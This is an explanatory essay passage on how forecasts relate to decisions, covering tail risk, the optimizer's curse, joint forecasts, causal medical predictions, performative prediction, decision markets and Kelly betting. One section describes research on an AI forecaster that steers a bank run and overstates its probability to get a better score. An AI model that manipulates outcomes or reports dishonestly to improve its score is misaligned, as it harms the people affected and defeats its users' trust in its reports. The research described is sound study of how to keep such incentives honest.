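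In a further reply, *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) ask whether refining the probability of a conflict from 15% to 17% would ever matter in practice. It would, but only for someone whose threshold for acting lies between those numbers. They also show that a small error in the probability of exceeding a level can correspond to an unlimited error in the level itself.

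Taleb's examples make a strong case against using the probability of one event as a stand-in for expected loss. They do not show that best-responding to a correct distribution over all possible losses leads to bad decisions, as long as the expected loss is finite. Tetlock and colleagues agree that forecasts of extreme risks should be full distributions, and suggest scoring them with log loss because of its severe penalties.

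However, no proper score can reliably check the tail of a forecast, which is the part that matters most. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that two forecasts can have enormously different tails and still have almost the same expected score. Suppose the largest losses follow a power law with α = 1, and a forecast is correct except in the top 0.1% of losses, where it has α = 2. Its excess log loss is about 0.0003 nats, but its expected loss is finite when the true one is infinite. If the error begins even further out, the excess log loss shrinks towards zero and the expected loss is still wrong.

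Statisticians have therefore looked for separate ways to check the tail of a forecast. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) defines calibration for extreme outcomes, and *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (2026) proposes scoring only the largest observations after rescaling them. Taleb would rather change the payoffs than improve the forecasts. A firm that insures against its largest losses limits how much a bad forecast can cost it, which also makes the regret bound useful again.

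### Choosing the highest estimate

The next problem can arise even when no payoff is extreme. A company is considering ten projects, all in fact worth 0. An analyst produces an independent, unbiased estimate for each, with normally distributed errors and a standard error of 1. The company chooses the project with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 1.54, so the company overestimates its gain by 1.54 on average.

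Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They show that people who take unbiased estimates at face value and choose the project with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the project that is truly best, which on average equals that project's value. The chosen project can't be worth more than the best one, so on average its estimate is at least as high as its value.

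The effect is weaker when the options differ in true value. With three options of equal value, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard errors. If their true values are one standard error apart, it is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of a simulation error in their original paper. The highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time in that case. At a separation of three standard errors, the average disappointment is 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time.

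A better-scoring forecaster can also lose to one with a constant bias. Suppose a rival analyst overstates each of the three options whose values are one standard error apart by exactly 1.5. The rival's mean squared error is 2.25, against 1 for the unbiased analyst. But the rival always ranks the options correctly, so a company that listens to the rival always picks the best one.

The curse arises because an unbiased estimate need not be calibrated. An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, but a company choosing among projects needs to know the average true value for a given estimate. In the example with ten worthless projects, the estimates are right on average across all ten, but projects estimated at 1.5 or −1.5 are all worth 0. When the company picks the highest estimate, it selects for positive errors. The mean squared error is 1 across all the projects but about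 2.7 for the chosen one, so the analyst's overall record makes the estimate the company acts on look more accurate than it is.

In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) stresses that the curse inflates the estimate for the chosen project but doesn't necessarily make the choice bad. When all the projects are worth the same, the company loses nothing by picking one rather than another. But if they are all worth 0 and the company also has a safe alternative worth 1, it gives up that alternative whenever the highest of the ten estimates exceeds 1. This happens about 82% of the time, so the average regret is about 0.82.

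The optimizer's curse can also lead to a bad choice when some estimates are more precise than others. In a discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a commenter describes ten boxes of gold coins. One holds 50 coins and is labeled correctly. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels have large random errors, and the highest is 60. Someone who picks the box with the highest label therefore gets 45 coins instead of 50.

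Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution describing what such options are usually worth. If true values are normally distributed with mean m and variance v, and the estimate has error variance s, the revised estimate is:

revised estimate = m + (v/(v + s)) × (estimate − m)

This is called shrinkage because it pulls each estimate towards the usual value. Noisier estimates move further. If m is 0 and both variances are 1, the highest of ten raw estimates averages 2.18. Shrinkage halves this to 1.09, which equals the average true value of the chosen option.

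With a correct prior, the revised estimate is the expected true value given everything the analyst has seen. The company's choice depends only on those estimates, so the choice adds no information about the errors, and the chosen option is worth its revised estimate on average, however many options there were. But the revision must use all the relevant information. If all the projects depend on the same uncertain market, the estimates for the other projects also provide information about the chosen one, and shrinking each estimate separately may not be enough.

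Several commenters in the same discussion asked where the prior should come from. When there are many similar options, an analyst can estimate it from the data. For example, if the estimates have a variance of 2 and their errors have a variance of 1, the true values must have a variance of about 1. This is the idea behind hierarchical Bayesian models, which Gelman and two co-authors proposed as a remedy in 2007.

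Correcting with a wrong prior can be worse than not correcting at all. Suppose the true values in the last example have a mean of 3, but the analyst still shrinks towards 0. The winner's raw estimate averages 5.18 and its true value 4.09. The revised estimate averages 2.59, further from the truth than the raw one, so the company might reject a good project. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for online experiments at Meta. In the 2026 version's simulations, standard shrinkage performed best when the prior was right, but got worse as the true effects moved away from it. The paper's hybrid method adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment, which makes it less sensitive to a wrong prior.

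The best correction also depends on the company's goal. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the methods suited to estimating the chosen option's value accurately differ from those suited to choosing with low regret.

### Correct forecasts of the wrong quantity

In the last example, every forecast is exactly right. A machine has a main pump and a backup, and each fails in a given month with probability 0.1. The machine stops only if both fail. A stoppage costs 100, and an inspection that prevents it costs 3, so the owner should pay for the inspection if the chance of a joint failure is above 0.03.

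The separate forecasts don't determine whether it is. The chance of a joint failure could be anywhere from 0, if the pumps never fail in the same month, to 0.1, if they always fail together, perhaps because they share a power supply. An owner who assumes that the pumps fail independently multiplies the two probabilities, gets 0.01 and skips the inspection. If the pumps always fail together, the owner loses 10 a month on average instead of 3. The forecasts for the individual pumps already have zero excess log loss, so no improvement in them could prevent this regret of 7.

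A forecaster who is less accurate about each pump could lead the owner to a better decision. Suppose a rival gives each pump a 0.12 chance of failure but knows that the pumps fail together. The rival's excess log loss is 0.002 nats per pump, but an owner who uses the rival's forecast pays for the inspection and has no regret. If we score forecasts for both pumps together, the rival scores better, with an excess log loss of 0.002 nats compared with 0.325 for the forecaster who assumes independence.

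A marginal forecast covers a single event, and a joint forecast covers a combination of events. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) illustrates the difference with two people who both give a coin a 1/3 chance of landing tails on any single toss. One thinks the tosses are independent, and the other thinks the coin either always lands heads or always lands tails. The first therefore gives ten tails in a row a probability of about 1 in 59,000, while the second gives it 1 in 3.

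The same problem arises in machine learning, where developers usually score each prediction separately. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that a model can minimise this marginal log loss and still lead to decisions no better than random guesses, whereas minimising joint log loss, which scores several predictions together, leads to good decisions. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) compared several methods for training neural networks to express uncertainty. Methods that performed similarly on single predictions differed clearly when the researchers scored ten predictions together.

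A user who has only marginal forecasts can still work out the range of possible joint probabilities. If the inspection cost more than 10, the owner could safely skip it, because the chance of a joint failure cannot exceed 0.1. But the range is often too wide to determine the best action. In an example from *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013), a player guesses the colour and shape of an object drawn from a container. The object is white with probability 0.3 and a sphere with probability 0.6. A player who guesses "white sphere" wins 540 if right and loses 50 if wrong. This guess is worth 56 on average and is easily the best choice if colour and shape are independent, but the player loses 50 every time if the container holds no white spheres.

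A complete joint forecast would solve the problem, but for 20 parts that can each work or fail, it has to cover more than a million combinations. It is usually easier to ask for the probability of the combination that affects the payoff, such as both pumps failing in the same month. The forecaster then has to know which event the decision depends on, but still doesn't need to know the owner's costs.

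## When the action changes the outcome that was forecast

A doctor who treats a patient because of a forecast of death changes the chance of death, whereas lighting heaters in an orchard doesn't change the chance of frost. The guarantees for people who best-respond don't cover cases like the doctor's, where a forecast with no excess log loss can lead to a harmful decision.

### Observing and intervening

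An observational probability is the chance of an outcome among cases with certain known features, when everyone acts as they usually do. An interventional probability is the chance of the outcome if someone sets the action, regardless of what people would usually do. For deaths among patients with asthma, statisticians write the first as P(death | asthma) and the second, if treatment is withheld, as P(death | asthma, do(no treatment)). A person or sequence model choosing between actions needs an interventional probability for each one.

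Suppose a hospital sees equal numbers of pneumonia patients with and without asthma. It has always given intensive treatment to those with asthma and never to the others.

| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | Intensive treatment | No intensive treatment |
| Deaths under usual care | 5% | 10% |
| Deaths if treated | 5% | 6% |
| Deaths if untreated | 20% | 10% |

A model fitted to the hospital's records forecasts a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma and 10% for the others. These are the true observational probabilities, so the model is calibrated and has no excess log loss. If the hospital has room to treat only half of its patients and picks those with the higher forecast risk, it will stop treating patients with asthma. Among 100 patients with asthma and 100 without, deaths will rise from 15 to 26. Even if treatment saved every patient without asthma, 20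 patients with asthma would still die.

A rival model that forecast a 20% risk of death for patients with asthma would lead the hospital to treat the right group. But only 5% of those patients died in the past, so the rival model's excess log loss on the records is 0.047 nats. Choosing the model with the lower log loss therefore means choosing the harmful one. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because they contain no untreated patients with asthma.

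### The pneumonia models of the 1990s

Researchers came close to making this mistake in a real project in the mid-1990s. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the aim was to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher forecast risk than a randomly chosen survivor.)

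However, another system in the project, which learned readable rules, had found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked well enough to bring their death rate below the overall rate.

The team used logistic regression instead of the neural networks. They knew several ways to correct the asthma error, such as retraining without those patients, but worried about similar errors they hadn't found. For example, if doctors also treated pregnant women aggressively, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody could have seen this by inspecting the network.

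Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more readable type of model to the records of 14,199 patients from the project, 10.86% of whom had died. Its AUC was slightly better than logistic regression's, 0.857 against 0.843, and it too learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. It learned the same about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also get earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can delete the asthma term from this model or change it so that asthma raises the risk. Either change depends on medical knowledge, because the records don't show how patients with asthma would fare without intensive care.

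In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired model as good for health insurers but unsafe for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under usual care, which is an observational question.

### Forecasts that come true because people act on them

In the hospital example, the new policy would make the forecasts visibly wrong, because 20% of the patients with a forecast of 5% would die. Acting on a forecast can also make it come true, and then the harm doesn't show up in the record. Suppose 50% of a group of patients would survive with treatment and 10% without it. A faulty model gives each of them a 10% chance of survival, so doctors reserve the treatment for patients with better prospects. Only 10% of the group then survive, and the model looks perfectly calibrated.

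This model would have failed a calibration check on older records, from when doctors still treated the group. If doctors had never treated the group, the model would have been calibrated both before and after deployment, and would have given them a reason to continue a bad policy. In the setting that van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) study in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment can't have changed outcomes, because each group's treatment either stayed the same or changed only where treatment had no effect.

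They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and their main result gives conditions under which this happens. They assume that patients differ in one yes/no feature, that doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and that doctors now treat only patients whose forecast is above a threshold. They also assume that the mix of patients doesn't change and that no outcome is certain in either group. If treatment doesn't make the forecast outcome less likely in either group, the AUC cannot fall. If that outcome is survival and doctors used to treat everyone, a model can therefore harm the patients who lose treatment and still pass a check on its AUC.

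Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate this with radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. Fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis but respond better to radiation. Suppose that 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months with or without radiotherapy, while 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive with it and 20% without it. A medical centre that has been treating everyone decides to limit side effects by treating only patients whose forecast probability of survival is above 0.5. If the two groups are equally common, overall survival falls from 50% to 40%, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

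A calibration check would show that something had changed, since only 20% of the patients with a forecast of 0.4 now survive. But calibration also gets worse when a model helps people. If doctors give an effective drug to everyone with a high forecast risk of a heart attack, fewer of them will have heart attacks than the model forecast. The model's AUC will also fall in the same simple setting, so a hospital that withdraws models whenever their scores get worse may withdraw a useful one.

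Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend measuring what happens to patients. They think the best method is a trial that gives randomly selected caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They also recommend building models that predict the outcome under each treatment. Their theorems may not hold when patients differ in more than one way or when doctors already treated some patients and not others, as in the pneumonia case.

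### Stable and optimal forecasts

A forecast may change outcomes through the actions of many people. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such forecasts performative. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

A forecast is performatively stable if, on the outcomes it produces, no other forecast would have a lower expected loss. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss when we judge every forecast on the outcomes that forecast would produce. Only optimality accounts for how changing the forecast would change the outcomes.

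In a simplified version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, announcing a probability q makes the true chance of an event 0.5 + 0.2q. The only stable forecast is 0.625, since announcing it makes the true chance 0.625. Its expected Brier score is 0.2344. Announcing 0.667 gives the lowest expected Brier score, 0.2333, even though that forecast is miscalibrated, with a true chance of only 0.633. It scores better because the higher true chance makes the event easier to predict.

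If a developer regularly retrains a model on new data, its forecasts will usually approach a stable value. In the example, the event happens 60% of the time after a forecast of 0.5. The developer then forecasts 0.6 and the event happens 62% of the time, and the next forecast, 0.62, is followed by a rate of 62.4%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (curved enough to have a clear minimum) and outcomes don't respond too strongly to the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms that learn continuously also converges to stability.

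Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close to each other, but the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that in general neither property implies the other. Both properties concern only prediction loss, so neither ensures a good outcome for the people affected.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. A newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. Announcing q makes the chance of a run q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9), so forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 each match the chance they produce. Retraining moves any starting forecast below 0.6 to 0.1 and any above 0.6 to 0.9. The bank's customers would much prefer a 0.1 chance of a run, but both forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.09.

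*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that a forecast is stable when the data it produces can't show that the forecast was suboptimal. The newspaper could therefore publish 0.9 every year, see banks fail at that rate, and find nothing wrong with its forecasts.

### Forecasters who gain by steering the decision

A forecaster that accounts for its own influence can score even better in the bank example. If it forecasts a run with certainty, the probability of a run becomes 0.946 and the expected Brier score is 0.054, the lowest available. The forecast that minimises expected log loss is also high, at about 0.97. Under both scores, the forecaster does best by making a run likely and overstating its probability.

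A proper score guarantees that an honest forecast has the best expected score only if the forecast can't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, which McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that without this assumption, every strictly proper score sometimes favours a dishonest forecast, even when exactly one honest forecast exists. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0.

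The size of the error depends on how much the forecaster influences the outcome. For a yes/no event scored with the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the truth is at most the forecast's distance from 0.5, multiplied by the largest rate at which the true chance changes with the forecast. The earlier forecast of 0.667 reaches this limit, since a distance of 0.167 times a rate of 0.2 is 0.033. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with randomly chosen responses, and found an average distance of 0.10 between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities.

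The problem also affects companies that ask experts which action to take. In the decision markets that Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, traders forecast the result of each possible action, and the company takes the action that looks best and cancels all bets on the others. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this can make lying profitable. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example.

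A company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever seems more likely to make a profit. The market forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays traders for improving on the previous forecast, using a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. If the trader is honest, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because the wind forecast didn't change. But if the trader corrects the solar forecast and falsely says that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 for the correction. The lie about wind goes untested because the company doesn't invest in it, and the company has a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5.

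Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honesty strictly best only if every action has some chance of being chosen. The company must also divide the score by the probability of the action it took. This division cancels the effect of the company's choice, so each trader's expected score is the same as if the company tried every action and scored every forecast. In the example, the honest trader would now expect to earn 2/9, while a trader who lied about wind would expect to lose about 0.10.

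The drawback is that the company must sometimes knowingly take the worse action. It can do this as rarely as it likes, but payments become more erratic the rarer it is. If the company takes the worse action 1% of the time, it must multiply the score by 100 on those occasions. An occasional worse investment may be acceptable in the energy example, but a hospital using this method would have to give some patients a treatment that it believed to be worse.

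The company could avoid randomising by asking a single expert only for a recommendation and paying the expert according to the result. If the expert earns a bonus whenever the chosen investment makes a profit, the expert's best strategy is to recommend the investment most likely to make one. But the company then learns no probabilities and can't combine the knowledge of several traders.

Changing the scoring rule is another option, but it has drawbacks too. For yes/no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct proper scores that keep the best forecast as close to honest as desired, if there is a known limit on how strongly outcomes respond to the forecast. However, the reward for accuracy then varies enormously between probabilities. An expert might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and only a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error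 arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes a simpler class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but in a model that also includes audits.

Developers can instead train a forecaster to treat outcomes as fixed, as ordinary retraining does. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this leads to honest forecasts and gives the forecaster no incentive to favor one stable forecast over another. But whether the newspaper ends up announcing 0.1 or 0.9 may then depend on chance.

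### When a biased forecast still ranks actions correctly

An estimate of an action's effect leads to the right choice as long as it falls on the same side of the user's threshold as the true effect. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) argues that biased data can therefore be the better choice when unbiased data are scarce. A small experiment gives unbiased but noisy estimates, which may fall on the wrong side of the threshold by chance. Ordinary business records are biased, but there are many more of them. If the bias isn't large enough to move the estimate across the threshold, enough records will lead to the right decision even though the estimated effect stays wrong.

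Predictions that ignore the action's effect can also work. Fernández-Loría and Provost used data on almost 14 million people from a randomised advertising experiment. One model estimated how much the ad raised each person's chance of buying. The other was trained on the 15% of people who hadn't been shown the ad, and predicted only who would buy without seeing it. At every level of spending, targeting people with the second model produced at least as many sales as targeting them with the first.

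Fernández-Loría, Hou and Loría (2022) explain why in the December 2026 version of *When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?*. Suppose an ad raises one person's chance of buying from 20% to 29% and another's from 10% to 15%. Their chances without the ad differ by 10 points, but the ad's effects differ by only about 4. If every estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, ranking the two people by estimated effect gets the order wrong 19% of the time, while ranking them by their estimated chance of buying without the ad gets it wrong only 1% of the time.

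This works because the person more likely to buy also responds more to the ad. In the hospital example the order is reversed, since the patients with the lower forecast risk benefit most from treatment. The advertising result also may not apply to other historical records, because it came from an experiment that assigned ads at random. Random assignment let the second model estimate a true interventional probability, the chance of a purchase if the company shows no ad, while the pneumonia models mixed the risk of treated patients with that of untreated ones.

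Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) found in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* that even a good forecast of what happens without action can lead to targeting the wrong people. They analysed an experiment with over 53,000 New York college students, in which random groups received reminders to renew their applications for financial aid. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who applied on time from 37% to 43%. Targeting students with a middling chance of applying without a reminder worked best, and targeting those most likely to apply also worked well. The obvious policy of targeting those least likely to apply did very badly. Athey and colleagues estimate that the college could have kept about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone by reminding only half of the students, chosen with their preferred method.

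An experiment can be small if it only needs to find which forecasts go with the largest effects. In one simulation by Fernández-Loría and colleagues, where a treatment shifted everyone's odds equally, treating 150 people achieved 99% of the possible gain from targeting. Estimating the effect separately for each of 50 groups required about 650,000 people to achieve the same gain. But when people with the same forecast responded differently, the small experiment achieved only 50% of the possible gain, and separate estimates did better once about 1,600 people had received the treatment.

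## Kelly betting and its exact link to log loss

For most users, a forecast's excess log loss sets only an upper bound, often a loose one, on what they can lose by trusting it. For a Kelly bettor the link is exact, because the payoff is the market's log loss minus the forecast's.

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who learns the results of baseball games over a private wire while other people are still taking bets at even odds. If the wire is always right, the gambler should bet everything each time, doubling the money with every game. If the wire is sometimes wrong, betting everything still gives the highest expected wealth, but the first wrong message leaves the gambler broke. Kelly asked what share of wealth the gambler should bet to make that wealth grow fastest in the long run.

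### From stakes to log loss

Suppose a contract that pays 1 if an event happens costs m, and a contract that pays 1 if it doesn't happen costs 1 − m. The prices add up to 1, so the seller takes no margin. A bettor spends a share b of their wealth on the first contract and the remaining 1 − b on the second. If the event happens, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by b/m, and if it doesn't, by (1 − b)/(1 − m).

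The logarithm of b/m is (−ln m) − (−ln b). This is the log loss of the market, which gave the event a probability of m, minus the log loss of a forecaster who gave it b. The same is true if the event doesn't happen. Logarithms add up over repeated bets, so:

ln(final wealth / starting wealth) = market's total log loss − bettor's total log loss

This identity holds for any sequence of outcomes, whatever the true probabilities are. It also shows how the bettor should choose b. The market's log loss doesn't depend on b, so a bettor who wants the highest expected log of wealth should minimise their own expected log loss. Log loss is a proper score, so the bettor does this by setting b equal to their belief. As Kelly remarked, the gambler "ignores the posted odds" when placing bets. The odds still affect how fast the money grows:

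expected growth per bet = market's excess log loss − bettor's excess log loss

Although the bettor spends all their wealth on every event, part of it is never at risk. At a price of 0.5, a bettor who puts 0.9 of their wealth on the event and 0.1 against it gets the same result as one who keeps 0.2 in cash and bets 0.8 on the event. In general, the bettor's net stake is the Kelly stake, which is (b − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on the event when their belief b is above the price m, and (m − b)/m against it when b is below m.

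Kelly called odds fair if they matched the true probabilities. At such odds, a gambler can't grow richer without private information, but one with a private wire can grow richer at exactly the rate at which the wire transmits information. In the frosty valley, if someone sold frost contracts at the almanac's 0.3 every evening, the sky-watcher's wealth would grow at 0.10 nats a night, which is the sky-watcher's resolution in log loss. Over 100 nights, that would typically multiply it by more than 20,000. The identity holds even when the odds aren't fair in this sense, as long as the prices add up to 1.

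Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, study markets in which everyone bets this way. The price is then the average of the participants' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Money moves towards participants with lower log loss, just as Bayes' rule moves probability towards hypotheses that predicted the data better. Nobody can end up with more than all the money in the market, which limits how far anyone's total log loss can fall below the market's. For a participant who starts with 1% of the money, the gap can never exceed ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, however long they trade.

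### Two forecasters and one price

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.6 and the market price is 0.5. Forecaster A predicts 0.45 and Forecaster B predicts 0.9. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why Prophet Arena, its test of language models on prediction-market questions, reports betting returns as well as Brier scores.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
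|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (true probability) | 0.24 | 0.673 |
| 0.5 (market price) | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.45 (A) | 0.2625 | 0.718 |
| 0.9 (B) | 0.33 | 0.984 |

Both forecasters score worse than the market, and B scores much worse than A. But if each stakes one unit on whichever side looks underpriced, A bets against the event and loses 0.2 per bet on average, while B bets on it and gains 0.2. B picks the profitable side but greatly overestimates the profit. Hubáček and Šír (2020), who also use B's forecast as an example in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, point out that B expects a return of 80% and gets 20%.

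A bettor with a fixed stake has a decision threshold equal to the price, so at a price of 0.5 the forecast affects the payoff only by being above or below 0.5. Kelly recognised that his rule didn't apply to such bettors. He described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, and said this gambler should put the dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

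If A and B reinvest and use full Kelly stakes, both lose. A stakes 10% of their wealth against the event, and B stakes 80% for it. By the identity, the log losses in the table give growth rates of 0.693 − 0.718 = −0.025 nats per bet for A and 0.693 − 0.984 = −0.291 for B. If the event happens in exactly 60 of 100 bets, A ends up with about 8% of the starting money and B with less than a trillionth of it. A bettor who knew the true probability would end up with 7.5 times the starting money.

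### Overbetting and fractional Kelly

B loses by overbetting, which means staking so much on a favourable bet that wealth grows more slowly or shrinks. Each win multiplies B's wealth by 1.8 and each loss multiplies it by 0.2, so B needs almost three wins to recover from one loss, but on average gets only three wins for every two losses. B's expected wealth still rises by 16% with every bet, because a few very lucky sequences would make B enormously rich.

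In this example, growth is fastest with a stake of 20% of wealth. It falls to zero at a stake of about 39%, and any larger stake makes wealth shrink. Staking half the ideal amount keeps about three quarters of the growth, while staking double loses money. A bettor who is unsure of the true probability therefore has a good reason to stake less than the Kelly formula recommends.

Many bettors do this by staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly stake, often one half. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to changing the forecast. If the bettor stakes a fraction λ of the Kelly amount, the net stake is λ(b − m)/(1 − m). A full Kelly bettor would stake exactly this amount if their belief were:

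effective belief = λb + (1 − λ)m

Fractional Kelly is therefore equivalent to full Kelly using a weighted average of the bettor's belief and the market price. With λ at one quarter, B's effective belief is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6. B then stakes 20% of their wealth and grows it at 0.020 nats per bet, the highest rate possible at this price.

| Staking rule | A's result per bet | B's result per bet |
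|---|---|---|
| One fixed unit | −0.20 units | +0.20 units |
| Full Kelly | −0.025 nats | −0.291 nats |
| Half Kelly | −0.011 nats | −0.002 nats |
| Quarter Kelly | −0.005 nats | +0.020 nats |

Which forecaster does better depends on the staking rule. A loses less than B with full Kelly stakes, but B does better under the other three rules. No Kelly fraction can make A profitable, because any blend of A's forecast of 0.45 with the price of 0.5 is below 0.5, so A always bets on the wrong side.

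The best fraction depends on how much the bettor knows compared with the market. Beygelzimer and colleagues give a Bayesian justification for a bettor whose belief comes from past cases. If the bettor has seen 25 cases and thinks the market price reflects another 75, the bettor should give their own belief a weight of 25/100 in the blend, which means quarter Kelly. Blending also helps against the optimizer's curse, as shrinking an estimate towards a prior does.

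Bill Benter, who built a computer system for betting on horse races in Hong Kong, used both kinds of correction. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker et al., 2026) reports that he combined his model's probabilities with those implied by the public's bets, then used fractional Kelly stakes to make the results less sensitive to estimation errors. He also limited his stakes because large bets would move the odds against him, an effect that the Kelly identity omits by treating the odds as fixed.

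### What a bookmaker's margin changes

Bookmakers set prices that add up to more than 1 and keep the difference as their margin. Grady and colleagues put this margin at about 5.3% for the football odds in KellyBench, a test in which language models bet on a simulated season. Adding the same margin to the example raises the price of each contract from 0.5 to 0.5265.

A bettor who spreads all their wealth over both contracts now pays the margin on all of it, which lowers growth by 0.052 nats per bet. Even someone who knows the true probability would lose about 0.03 nats per bet. The bettor has to keep the money that used to go into offsetting bets in cash, and Kelly shows that the best stake now depends on the odds. That stake falls from 20% of wealth to about 16%, and the best growth rate falls by almost half, to 0.011 nats per bet.

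When prices include a margin, a forecaster needs more than a lower log loss than the market's to profit. Suppose the true probability is 0.52 and the forecaster predicts 0.52. The forecaster has a lower log loss than a market whose prices imply 0.5 after removing the margin, but can't expect to profit because the contract costs 0.5265. With three or more outcomes, the margin can also lead a growth-maximising bettor to buy some contracts that lose money on average, because they pay out when the bettor's other contracts don't.

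### Profiting with a worse forecast than the market's

B's success with fixed stakes illustrates a more general argument by Hubáček and Šír. A bookmaker has to name a price, and the bettor can then choose a side. If the price is too low and the forecast is too high, the true probability lies between them, so the bettor chooses the profitable side however large the forecast's error is. But if the forecast errs in the same direction as the price and by more, the bettor chooses the losing side.

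In one of their examples, the true probability is 0.5 and the market price is 0.3. A forecaster who says 0.7 has the same expected log loss as the market, so full Kelly betting gives zero expected growth. With fixed stakes, this forecaster bets on the event and earns an average of 0.67 per unit staked. Half Kelly bets as if the forecast were 0.5, the average of 0.7 and 0.3, which is the true probability, so wealth grows at an average of 0.087 nats per bet. With fixed stakes, a forecaster who said 0.1 would bet against the event and lose an average of 0.29 per unit staked.

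Hubáček and Šír turn this into a theorem about fixed stakes. If the price and the forecast are each right on average across all events with a given true probability, then no forecast can earn more than one whose errors are perfectly negatively correlated with the market's. Even knowing the true probabilities wouldn't earn more, because it would lead to the same bets.

Bettors can't deliberately achieve a perfect negative correlation without knowing the market's errors, but a weaker correlation can also help. Hubáček and Šír simulated bettors who each called about 70% of outcomes correctly. With fixed stakes, those whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the price made an average profit of 3.1%, while those with a correlation of 0.95 lost 5.5%. They therefore propose training a betting model to minimise its squared error minus a reward for differing from the price. This trades a worse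 score for bets that the market is less likely to have priced correctly.

The argument requires the bettor to give up growth-optimal staking, because with full Kelly stakes, growth depends only on the difference between the two log losses, not on the correlation between the errors. Hubáček and Šír consider giving up full Kelly a small sacrifice, since it is optimal only for someone who knows the true probabilities. They also acknowledge that decorrelation can reduce the profits of a bettor whose forecasts are already better than the market's.

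A more serious limit is that the price must be wrong in a way that the bettor's information reveals. The theorem assumes that, across events with the same true probability, the average price equals that probability. This is different from calibration, and a price can have both properties only if it always equals the true probability, in which case nobody can profit. So if the assumption holds and the price is ever wrong, the price is miscalibrated, and in a market without a margin a bettor could profit just by studying past prices and outcomes. Hubáček and Šír support the assumption by comparing basketball odds with how often teams won, but that comparison tests calibration instead.

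The same problem affects their claim that bettors have a built-in advantage over bookmakers. If the true probability, the price and the forecast are three independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the bettor picks the right side two thirds of the time. But a bettor who always forecast 0.5 would pick the right side three quarters of the time. The profit comes from a price that contains no information, which a real bookmaker would be unlikely to offer for long.

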